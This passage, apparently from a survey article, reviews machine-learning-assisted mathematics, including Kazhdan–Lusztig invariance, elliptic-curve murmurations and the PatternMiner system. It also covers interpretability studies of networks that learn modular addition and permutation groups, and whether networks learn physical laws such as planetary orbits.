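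The original network had the advantage that nobody needed to guess the form of the relationship. Fitting a straight line to the same inputs would have missed the ratio, although it might still have revealed that λ and μ matter. It is also easier to show in hindsight that a simpler method works than to choose it in advance. Still, people did the difficult steps, which were deciding to compare the two kinds of invariant, recognising the slope and proving the theorem.

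### Permutations and the shape of an interval

Williamson's project concerned permutations, which are reorderings of a list. An inversion is a pair of entries in the wrong order. The permutation 3412 has four inversions because 3 and 4 both come before 1 and 2. The Bruhat graph has one point for each permutation, and an arrow leads from u to v if swapping two entries of u produces v and increases the number of inversions. The interval from u to v is the set of permutations on any path of arrows from u to v. For example, the interval from 1234 to 3412 contains 14 permutations.

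Every interval has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which contains information about how groups can act on vector spaces. The polynomial for the interval from 1234 to 3412 is 1 + q. A complicated recurrence defines these polynomials, but how their properties arise from it has remained obscure, according to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*. The permutations of a list are the best-known example of a Coxeter group, a group built from reflections. All Coxeter groups have Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, and mathematicians took from 1979 to 2014 to prove that no such polynomial has a negative coefficient.

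In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval, that is, on which permutations lie above which. This combinatorial invariance conjecture applies to all Coxeter groups.

If the conjecture is true, a function from shapes to polynomials exists, and a network might learn it. The DeepMind researchers trained a graph network on unlabelled intervals, and its predictions were good enough to be worth examining. They used attribution to find the part of each graph that most influenced the prediction, then counted which swaps the arrows in that part represented. Swaps involving the first or last object in the list were more common than expected, even though the network's input did not include which swap each arrow represented.

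This led the team to notice that such swaps split every interval into a hypercube (a square or cube generalised to any number of dimensions) and an interval of permutations with one object fewer. In *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2022), Blundell, Buesing and three colleagues, who had all worked on the 2021 paper, turned this into a new formula for the polynomial. They proved the formula, but finding the right hypercube requires the labels. They therefore conjectured that any hypercube meeting certain conditions on the unlabelled graph gives the same answer. If true, the conjecture would imply combinatorial invariance for permutations.

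Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved the hypercube conjecture for all intervals that start from the unshuffled list, the first non-trivial class to be settled. Mathematicians already knew that invariance holds for these intervals. Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026), in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, proved for every Coxeter group that an interval's shape determines the coefficient of q. This proves the full combinatorial invariance conjecture for intervals of length at most six. For permutations, the length is the difference in the number of inversions between the interval's two ends.

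In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the full conjecture by an unreleased language model, one of the results announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *PatternMiner*, whose researchers had been working on intervals of length 13, describes the conjecture as resolved.

Two questions related to combinatorial invariance remain open. The first is a stronger version that breaks intervals into smaller pieces called flipclasses. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) describes it as unsettled apart from the cases proved there. The second is the hypercube conjecture, which doesn't follow from invariance because invariance guarantees only that some function of an interval's shape gives the polynomial, not that every suitable hypercube can be used to compute it.

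Mathematicians still want practical ways to calculate the polynomial from the shape. Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, give an algorithm for a family of intervals that includes every interval starting from a permutation with at most one inversion. They developed the mathematics without AI and consider the approach worthwhile however the conjecture is resolved.

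### A pattern in the averages of elliptic curves

The third case involved machine learning, but the network came after the discovery. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables. Number theorists want to know its rational solutions, in which x and y are both fractions or whole numbers. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent rational solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares y² + y = x³ + x² + x, which has rank 0 and only two rational solutions, (0, 0) and (0, −1), with y² + y = x³ − x, which has rank 1 and infinitely many. No known algorithm computes the rank of every curve.

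Counting solutions modulo a prime is easier. For p = 11, we can try all 121 pairs of numbers from 0 to 10 and keep those for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder after division by 11. The curve of rank 1 has 16 such solutions. The Frobenius trace a_p is p minus this count, so a₁₁ = 11 − 16 = −5. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions and therefore lower traces. The traces for all primes below 100 sum to 31 for the curve of rank 0 and −14 for the curve of rank 1.

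He and colleagues represented each curve by its list of traces. Principal component analysis gave a weighted sum of the traces that separated curves of different rank. The weights rose and fell in waves as the primes increased.

The researchers also averaged the traces directly. They grouped curves by whether the rank was even or odd and by the conductor N, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity. For each prime, they then computed

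m(p) = average of a_p over all curves in the group.

The traces of any single curve look erratic, but the average m(p) oscillates smoothly as p grows. The waves for even and odd rank move in opposite directions, so at some primes the curves of odd rank have fewer solutions on average, contrary to the usual tendency. The researchers named the pattern murmurations, after the shifting shapes of starling flocks. Groups of curves with larger conductors show the same waves when the averages are plotted against p/N instead of p.

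Experts had studied databases of these curves for many years without noticing the pattern. Yang-Hui He and colleagues credit the discovery to how they represented and averaged the data, not to a complex model. A spreadsheet can calculate the averages, but someone has to decide to average over curves at a fixed prime. Mathematicians had usually fixed a curve and summed over primes.

### What the networks learned instead

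Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao sums, and convolutional neural networks for elliptic curves*, trained networks to predict a curve's rank from its traces. They used four groups of 36,000 to 40,000 curves, each covering a different range of conductors. With traces for the 1,229 primes below 10,000, accuracy on held-out curves was between 98.3 and 99.8 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for always guessing rank 1.

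Mathematicians already had a good way to estimate the rank, the Mestre–Nagao sum:

S = (1/log b) × sum over primes p ≤ b of (log p / p) × a_p.

As b grows, mathematicians expect S to approach ½ minus the rank. For the two example curves and primes below 100, S is 0.27 for rank 0 and −0.93 for rank 1. These values are still some way from the expected ½ and −½, but they already separate the two curves. The weights in this sum are largest for small primes and shrink smoothly as p increases, whereas murmurations would produce weights that oscillate.

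Bieri and colleagues measured the saliency of each prime throughout training. Early on it oscillated, much like the murmurations, and later it decayed smoothly, resembling the Mestre–Nagao weights. Yang-Hui He and colleagues conclude that Mestre–Nagao sums ultimately dominate the signals from such tools. Someone who had examined saliency only after training a network to high accuracy might therefore have found a formula that number theorists already knew.

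The oscillations depend on the range of primes, however. When Bieri and colleagues used only primes below 10,000, oscillations appeared only for curves with conductors below 10,000. When they included all primes up to the largest conductor in each group, oscillations appeared in every group and lasted longer in training. These networks were slightly less accurate, at 96.6 per cent for the largest conductors, compared with 98.3 per cent when using only primes below 10,000.

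The resemblance to Mestre–Nagao weights doesn't prove that a trained network calculates this sum. Saliency describes a network well only if the network's output is close to a weighted sum of its inputs. Bieri and colleagues tested this on 1,000 curves. During the first three passes through the data, a weighted sum gave the same predicted rank as the network for every curve. Later the sum matched poorly, with a typical error of at least 30 per cent of the change in the network's score that it was meant to approximate. The early oscillations are therefore better supported as a description of the network than the later decay is.

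### What has been proved about murmurations

In *Murmurations*, Nina Zubrilina (2023) proved that the same kind of wave occurs in modular forms and gave an exact formula for it. Modular forms are highly symmetric functions with their own lists of traces. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has the same traces as one of them, but most modular forms in Zubrilina's families don't come from elliptic curves. Her theorem is about the average over all the forms, so it doesn't determine the average over the few that come from elliptic curves.

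Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, conjectured an explicit formula for the murmurations of elliptic curves when the curves are ordered by the size of the coefficients in their equations rather than by conductor. The formula agrees well with their data, and they proved a related statement about a smoother average.

Some of the other theorems depend on an assumption. Bober, Booker and colleagues (2023) proved in *Murmurations of modular forms in the weight aspect* that murmurations exist in another family of modular forms if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. This hypothesis concerns the zeros of L-functions, which are built from sequences such as the traces.

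The networks' accuracy also depends on the definition of rank. Bieri and colleagues trained theirs to predict the analytic rank, which is the order to which the curve's L-function vanishes at a particular point. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture states that this equals the rank defined by rational solutions. In September 2026 Bieri and colleagues still described the equality as expected. Mathematicians proved it decades ago for curves of analytic rank 0 and 1, which are 85 to 95 per cent of the curves in each of the four groups.

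### A model simple enough to read

Some researchers avoid having to interpret a network by choosing a model they can read directly. *Machines Learn Number Fields, But How?* (Lee and Lee, 2024) uses decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests, such as whether a number is greater than 3.

Lee and Lee studied number fields. We get a number field by adding solutions of a polynomial equation, such as √2, to the rational numbers, along with everything that arithmetic can then produce. Its Galois group consists of the symmetries that rearrange these numbers but preserve addition and multiplication. Replacing √2 with −√2 throughout is one such symmetry. Lee and Lee took fields with 4, 6, 8, 9 or 10 symmetries and asked whether a model could identify the group from a sequence of whole numbers called the zeta coefficients. Each coefficient counts the ideals of a given size, where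 an ideal is a special set of the field's integers.

Lee and Lee looked at which coefficients the trees used to classify the groups. They then worked out how a group affects these coefficients and proved new criteria for identifying it.

Fields with four symmetries show why a rule of this kind can work. The group is either cyclic, so that repeating one symmetry produces all four, or of a second type in which doing any symmetry twice changes nothing. Take a prime p and let a be the number of ideals of size p². For all but a few exceptional primes, a depends on how many times we must repeat a certain symmetry, associated with p, before everything returns to its starting place:

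| Repetitions needed | Number of ideals of size p² | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Both |
| 2 | 2 | Both |
| 4 | 0 | Cyclic only |

At the exceptional primes, a is never zero for either group. A single zero therefore proves that the group is cyclic. In a cyclic field, half of all primes give a zero, so a tree that checks ten such coefficients will rarely misclassify such a field. Finding no zero among finitely many primes is strong evidence for the other group, but not a proof.

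The step from model to theorem was short because a question in a decision tree already resembles a mathematical criterion. Mathematicians still had to explain why the threshold worked and prove that it held for every field, not just those in the data.

### Language models that interpret small networks

In the projects so far, people chose the question, inspected the model and stated the conjecture. Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, gave these jobs to a language model. In their system, released in November 2026, the language model starts with a broad mathematical goal, designs a prediction task, generates examples with mathematical software and trains a small model, such as a decision tree or a neural network. It then examines the trained model, proposes a conjecture and searches for counterexamples, which it uses in the next round. It can attempt a proof at any time.

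Zeng and colleagues applied the system to five problems from a well-known survey by the mathematician Richard Stanley. The problems all concern whole numbers that are known, or expected but not proved, never to be negative. Such numbers often count something, but nobody knew what, if anything, these numbers counted.

| Problem | Pattern suggested by a small model | New theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | Two conditions, both already known | A common kind of test for zeros always misses some |
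| Kronecker coefficients | Two bounds, both already known | None |
| Row sums of character tables | A pairing rule, later refuted | A faster calculation for some row sums |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Rules based on one feature, later refuted | Limits on how invariance could fail at length 13 |
| Monomial immanants | None reported for the theorem | No negative coefficients in a larger family |

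The patterns from the small models were mostly known or wrong, and the new theorems mostly came from other parts of the process. For the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, for example, the two best one-question rules were right in 30 of 33 cases, but both failed on an example the system had set aside. The theorem came from algebra and earlier computer calculations. OpenAI's proof of the full conjecture then made that theorem unnecessary.

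The clearest sign that looking inside a network can help came from the Schubert problem. Schubert structure constants count the geometric arrangements that satisfy several conditions. For instance, exactly one point lies on two lines in general position, and none lies on three. The task was to swap two neighbouring values in one of the permutations that describe the conditions, so that the resulting constant is positive. A transformer had learned to choose such swaps almost perfectly, and two language-model agents had to write a mathematical rule for choosing them.

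Both agents saw the transformer's choices. One also saw what happened when the researchers copied the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, from one example to another. That agent's rule gave valid swaps for both examples in 214 of 249 new pairs, compared with 174 for the other agent's rule. The transformer itself was right on 248 pairs.

The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small. Each condition had one agent and one session of up to an hour, so some of the difference may come from luck in which ideas each agent tried. The 249 pairs also come from only 22 families of related permutations. When every family counts equally, the difference shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 10.

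Another test on the same problem was less favourable to interpretation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network designed to separate another network's internal activity into meaningful features. Its best feature scored 0.9854 out of 1 at identifying zero constants, and the best of an equal number of random weighted sums of the same activity scored 0.9855.

The language model also made mistakes that a mathematician would probably have avoided. It trained a classifier whose output changed when two permutations were swapped, although the constant it was predicting stays the same. In the Kronecker study, it tried to apply a published theorem without all of its conditions.

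Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a Schubert constant is zero by ignoring some of the dimensions in the problem. The system searched for zeros that such tests miss unless they keep many dimensions, and it found examples that needed five, then six, then seven. Its most revealing failure was that it kept collecting larger examples until the researchers told it to look for a construction that works for every size. It then proved one of the main results, that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough.

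## Can the method a network uses be read from its weights?

In the Schubert experiment, a language model wrote a better rule when it could see part of a transformer's internal workings. But nobody knew the transformer's full method, so nobody could tell how much of it the rule captured. To test how well they can read a network, researchers often choose tasks simple enough to do by hand, such as adding hours on a clock, where they already know every right answer and only have to work out the network's method.

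### Adding on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions for training. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the held-out ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its held-out accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

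Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network adds angles, as a clock does. For the inputs a and b, their account has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons (another word for a network's units) combine the two points using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
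3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

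### Reading frequencies and deleting them

Fourier analysis splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding and found only six of the 56 possible frequencies noticeably present. The later layers made significant use of five. A sum of five waves of the form cos w(a + b − c) explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a single frequency.

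Neurons in large language models may also have more clearly defined roles than most researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open model have one main role, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

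A wave in the weights could still have no effect on the answer, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by deleting frequencies from the outputs. Deleting any of the five greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. This is good evidence that the network relies on those five frequencies and that the rest is mostly noise.

The same deletions show that from about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, while the network's accuracy hardly changed, its answers to the training questions came to depend more and more on the five frequencies. The held-out accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its remaining memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this loss to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the delayed jump did not occur.

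### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with the modulus 59 and found that some seemed to use a different method. They call this method the pizza, and they call the method of adding angles the clock. The pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the line through 2 and 8. A network can therefore find the sum from the line that the midpoint is on.

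This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, although their sums are 8 and 10. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A network can make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are close to opposite on one circle are usually not close to opposite on another.

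The two methods give different scores:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

In the pizza method, the score a network gives the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where values near 0 mean that distance explains almost all the variation in that score. The value was 0.85 for an ordinary transformer and 0.17 for one whose attention was fixed, so that it could not use attention to multiply its inputs. When they kept only one of the second network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula 75 per cent. The clock method has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily produce.

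Many networks may use neither method. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these networks' methods for future study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate methods. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each supposed type, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the inputs to these neurons. Plotted along these directions, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints would. If the angles had already been added, they would have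 formed a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Their result casts doubt on the second step of Nanda and colleagues' account, but not on the circles or the five frequencies. The deletions by Nanda's team had shown that the outputs depend on waves in a + b, but both methods produce such waves. The two types of network still differ in how much their scores depend on distance, so whether they use two methods or two versions of one depends partly on how detailed a description should be.

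### Permutations as matrices

Unlike addition, applying two permutations (reorderings of objects) generally gives a different result if their order is swapped. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs (a, b). The correct output for each pair is ab, the result of applying b and then a.

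In their account, the network uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The simplest representation uses 5 × 5 matrices, in which an entry is 1 if the permutation moves an object from the column's position to the row's position, and 0 otherwise. The matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, counts the objects that stay in place.

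According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and takes the trace. The trace is 5 if c is right, because undoing it returns all five objects to their places, and at most 3 otherwise. The network they studied most closely used more compact 4 × 4 matrices, along with a number that is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock is a special case of this method.

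Scores calculated this way explained 85 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers removed the 4 × 4 matrix of ab from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

### Permutations as cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network's neurons perform simple tests, such as whether ab takes object 1 to place 5, and the network multiplies no matrices except the numbers 1 and −1.

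For example, a pair of neurons can test whether the product ab takes object 1 to place 5. First b takes object 1 to some place m, then a takes whatever is at some place n to place 5. The product takes object 1 to place 5 only if m and n are the same. One neuron assigns the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five places and subtracts the number for n from the number for m, which gives zero if the places match. Neurons in these networks cannot output negative values, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative results. One of the two is therefore active whenever ab does not take object 1 to place 5. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of object and place, and together they rule out every wrong answer.

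The permutations that move object 1 to the same place form a coset, which is one of the equal-sized blocks that a smaller group divides a larger one into. The neuron's response to b depends only on which of five cosets b belongs to. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and found this pattern in almost every neuron, though the kind of coset varied. When they removed the neurons that lacked the pattern, 126 of the networks lost no accuracy.

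The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the answers to the 25 tests, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no, are also the entries of the 5 × 5 matrix of ab. A network that only performs the tests will therefore contain this matrix without multiplying anything. Finding the matrix in the neurons, or showing that the network depends on it, does not show how the network calculated it.

Better evidence would come from changes whose effects the accounts predict differently. Stander and colleagues tried several changes, with these average results:

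| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Let neurons output absolute values | 100% |

The last change also reduced the loss, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. The reduction makes sense if neurons test for zero, because a single neuron can then detect both positive and negative differences.

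### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made similar changes to a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and the results went in the same direction. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but they give only weak evidence for an explanation that passes them.

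Wu and colleagues combine the two accounts. Each permutation of four objects has a matrix that moves the four corners of a tetrahedron onto one another. For five objects, the matrices move five corners evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each neuron takes a corner moved by one input and a corner moved by the other, computes how far each lies along a fixed direction, and subtracts one result from the other. Each result depends on a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, but it can take only five values, one for each corner, which gives Stander and colleagues' cosets.

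A complete set needs a neuron for every pair of corners, 25 in all. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks often learned one 4 × 4 representation and less often another of the same size, a result that had puzzled them. The less common one needs at least ten points instead of five, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then tested how complete their explanation was by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. A program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. The ideal network treats all questions alike, so running it on one question gives the margin by which the right answer outscores the others on every question. The program then calculates the most that the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever this maximum difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right.

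For 45 of 100 networks, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question. For about half of the networks it proved nothing. Many of these departed from the explanation, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. A program based on the coset account proved nothing for any of the 100.

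A high bound is strong evidence that an explanation covers nearly everything that matters. A bound of zero is harder to interpret. The coset account does not specify the output weights or all the values that neurons assign to cosets, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about them. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

### Can one description fit every network?

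McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for a description that covers the clock, the pizza and other networks that add. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 is the only hour that leaves remainder 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. To add 10 and 3, we could find both remainders of the sum and then look for the hour that fits.

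A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate cosets. A neuron that follows a wave of one frequency is active for the numbers near the wave's peak. These numbers form an approximate coset, which lacks the sharp edges of a true one. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, so a few frequencies together are enough to identify the answer.

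They also prove how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. With the modulus 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The frequency counts in their trained networks fitted this pattern for both prime and composite moduli, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, where the number of frequencies was about half the modulus.

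The description fits so many networks partly because it leaves out how each one combines its inputs, which was the subject of the dispute over clocks and pizzas. McCracken and colleagues tested the description only on modular addition. They suggest that it also applies to permutations, but their suggestion relies on the coset account, which gave no proved bound when Wu and colleagues tested it.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) predicted, before training, part of what a network would learn. For permutations of five objects, an embedding can vary in 120 independent directions. Using only the table of correct answers, they calculated two sets of 16 directions, either of which should be enough for the task. In unrestricted networks, a median of 90.5 per cent of the embedding lay in one of these sets after training, up from about 13 per cent at random initialisation.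 When they restricted a network to one of these sets from the start, it generalised after 150 training steps instead of 64,050.

This prediction was correct and made in advance, so it is more convincing than a pattern found afterwards, but it concerns the information a network keeps, not how it combines its inputs. Apart from a constant, the set corresponding to the common 4 × 4 representation contains everything needed for both the matrix account and the tests of where objects go, so the result does not favour either.

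### Readable but not used

As Gambhir and colleagues warned, a probe can find a quantity that the network does not use. To check whether the network does use it, researchers intervene by deleting or changing the quantity, then see whether the network's answers change.

Networks trained on group operations contain several quantities that are easy to read but have little effect. Examples are the sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' embedding and three of the six circles in a pizza network. Keeping only the main three circles gave an accuracy of at least 91 per cent, while keeping only the other three gave 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and later fell out of use.

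Chughtai and colleagues' network gives the clearest case of neurons carrying information that the next layer doesn't use. In the neurons that handle the 4 × 4 matrices, the separate matrices of a and b accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in activity, and the matrix of ab for only 11 per cent. A probe would easily find a and b, but removing their components from the neurons' output did not change the loss. The neurons need a and b as inputs, but the next layer uses only ab.

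Researchers can also miss a method that a network does use, because they look for it in the wrong form. Networks that multiply numbers with a prime modulus seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messy method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the frequencies become few and clear if we first reorder the numbers. For the modulus 7, we can list them as the powers of 3, which are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network turns multiplication into addition in the same way and then uses circles to do the addition.

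### Do the networks learn general concepts?

A mathematician who knows a group's operation also knows general facts about it, such as whether the order of the inputs matters. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for such facts in networks trained on 15 groups. They used probes and compared the networks' answers, but did not delete any part of the networks.

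Kvinge and colleagues tested whether networks learn commutativity, the fact that a + b = b + a, from modular addition. They trained five transformers on 80 per cent of the 10,000 addition questions modulo 100. During training, the networks' answers to a + b and b + a agreed more often than their answers to other pairs of questions with the same sum. When one number was left out of the training data entirely, the networks mostly gave wrong answers to questions containing it, but their answers for the two orders still matched more often than the 1 per cent expected from guessing. Kvinge and colleagues consider each result weak alone but the two suggestive together. Some of the agreement may come from the transformer's design, which uses the same embedding for a number in either position.

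The networks showed no sign of recognising the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Their accuracy on questions that include it followed their overall accuracy. A special rule for the identity would also improve accuracy little, because only 199 of the 10,000 questions for the modulus 100 include 0. No network could reliably answer g + 0 for a number g that was missing from its training data. However, that test may be impossible to pass, because if a network has separate weights for inputs and outputs, nothing in its training connects the input symbol for g with the output symbol for g.

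The probes found subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, such as the even numbers under addition modulo 100. Kvinge and colleagues trained probes to tell whether both inputs belonged to a subgroup, then trained others to do the same for random sets of the same size. The probes generally did much better on the real subgroups, but results varied between runs. For permutations of five objects, transformers that learned the task within 20 to 50 passes through the data showed no trace of the subgroup of even permutations, but those that took more than 100 passes showed signs of it.

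## Does a network that predicts accurately contain the law behind the data?

Researchers can check a network's answers to all 12,769 problems in addition modulo 113, but a law of physics covers endlessly many situations, and any data set contains only a few of them. A network that predicts planetary orbits accurately may do so only for orbits like those in its training data, or it may also be right about situations the data didn't include, such as a star that suddenly loses half its mass. It may also compute something internally, such as the force of gravity, that plays the same part in its predictions as in the law. Accuracy within the training range doesn't guarantee accuracy outside it or an internal computation that matches the law.

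### Angles measured from the Sun

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) gave early evidence that a network can find the right internal quantities. It describes SciNet, a network modelled on how a physicist works. One part turns observations into a few latent variables, and another has to answer a question about the system using only those variables.

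In the best test of this idea, SciNet received the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth on one date, and had to predict both directions each week for up to 50 weeks. The data came from a simulation with circular orbits. The typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle. The researchers then plotted the two latent variables against the directions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Each latent variable was a weighted sum of those two angles, although SciNet was trained only on angles measured from Earth.

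The narrow layer barely constrained the network here, because the network had two inputs, two latent variables and two outputs, so it could have passed the original angles straight through. The researchers prevented this by requiring each latent variable to change by a fixed amount every week. Mars moves about 3.7 degrees every week as seen from the Sun, but anywhere between 5 degrees forwards and 2.5 degrees backwards as seen from Earth, because Earth regularly overtakes it. Only the angles measured from the Sun fit the rule. A weighted sum of two steadily changing angles also changes steadily, which explains why the network stored mixtures of these angles rather than the angles themselves.

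The input also contained half of the answer, because the direction from Earth to the Sun is opposite to the direction from the Sun to Earth. The network had to compute only the angle of Mars. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeats the test, again assuming that the hidden variables change steadily, and also finds weighted sums. On real, elliptical orbits the angles don't change quite steadily, so the rule would fit less well.

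In other tests the narrow layer mattered more. Iten and colleagues gave SciNet 50 positions of a damped pendulum and three latent variables. It stored the damping in one and the stiffness in another, and left the third nearly constant, which showed that two numbers were enough. For a collision between two particles, the researchers allowed only one latent variable, and SciNet used it to store the total angular momentum.

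More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained six video-generating models to predict how an object hanging from a ceiling moves in an earthquake, using a loss that didn't penalise violations of physics. All six reproduced resonance, in which the swings grow large when the shaking matches the object's natural rhythm. Five also reproduced subtler effects, such as large swings taking longer than small ones. When the object started from 60 degrees, five followed the correct motion if they had seen two seconds of history, but only one did so from a single frame. A model may therefore have learned how the object moves and still fail because it misjudges the starting state. These tests compare outputs with the correct motion, so they don't show which quantities the models compute internally.

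### Two descriptions of the same orbit

Correct outputs leave the internal question open because quite different calculations can give the same path. Take a planet orbiting a star at the origin, in units where the star's pull at distance r is 1/r². Newton's law gives the planet's acceleration as

**r**'' = −**r**/r³,

where **r** is its position. For a short time step h, this gives an approximate rule for the next position:

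next = 2 × current − previous − h² × current/r³.

The rule needs only the two latest positions and the force.

Kepler's description, which is older, contains no force. The planet moves on an ellipse with the star at one focus,

r = p/(1 + e cos(θ − θ₀)),

where θ is the planet's direction, θ₀ the direction of its closest approach, e the elongation of the ellipse and p its size. The line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which sets the pace. Someone can fit p, e and θ₀ to earlier positions and simply continue around the curve.

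Newton's and Kepler's methods predict the same orbit. Suppose the planet's distance from the star varies between 0.5 and 1.5. Its speed is 1.73 at the closest point and 0.58 at the farthest. In Newton's description, the star's pull changes the planet's speed. In Kepler's, the speed follows from the equal-areas law, which makes distance times speed the same at these two points (0.5 × 1.73 and 1.5 × 0.58 are equal apart from rounding).

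Each description also contains enough information to recover the other. Squaring the ellipse formula gives the force from the direction alone:

1/r² = (1 + e cos(θ − θ₀))²/p².

Conversely, the distance r and speed v at any one moment give a, half the length of the ellipse, through 1/a = 2/r − v². The value of 1/a is 4 − 3 = 1 at the closest point and 1.33 − 0.33 = 1 at the farthest.

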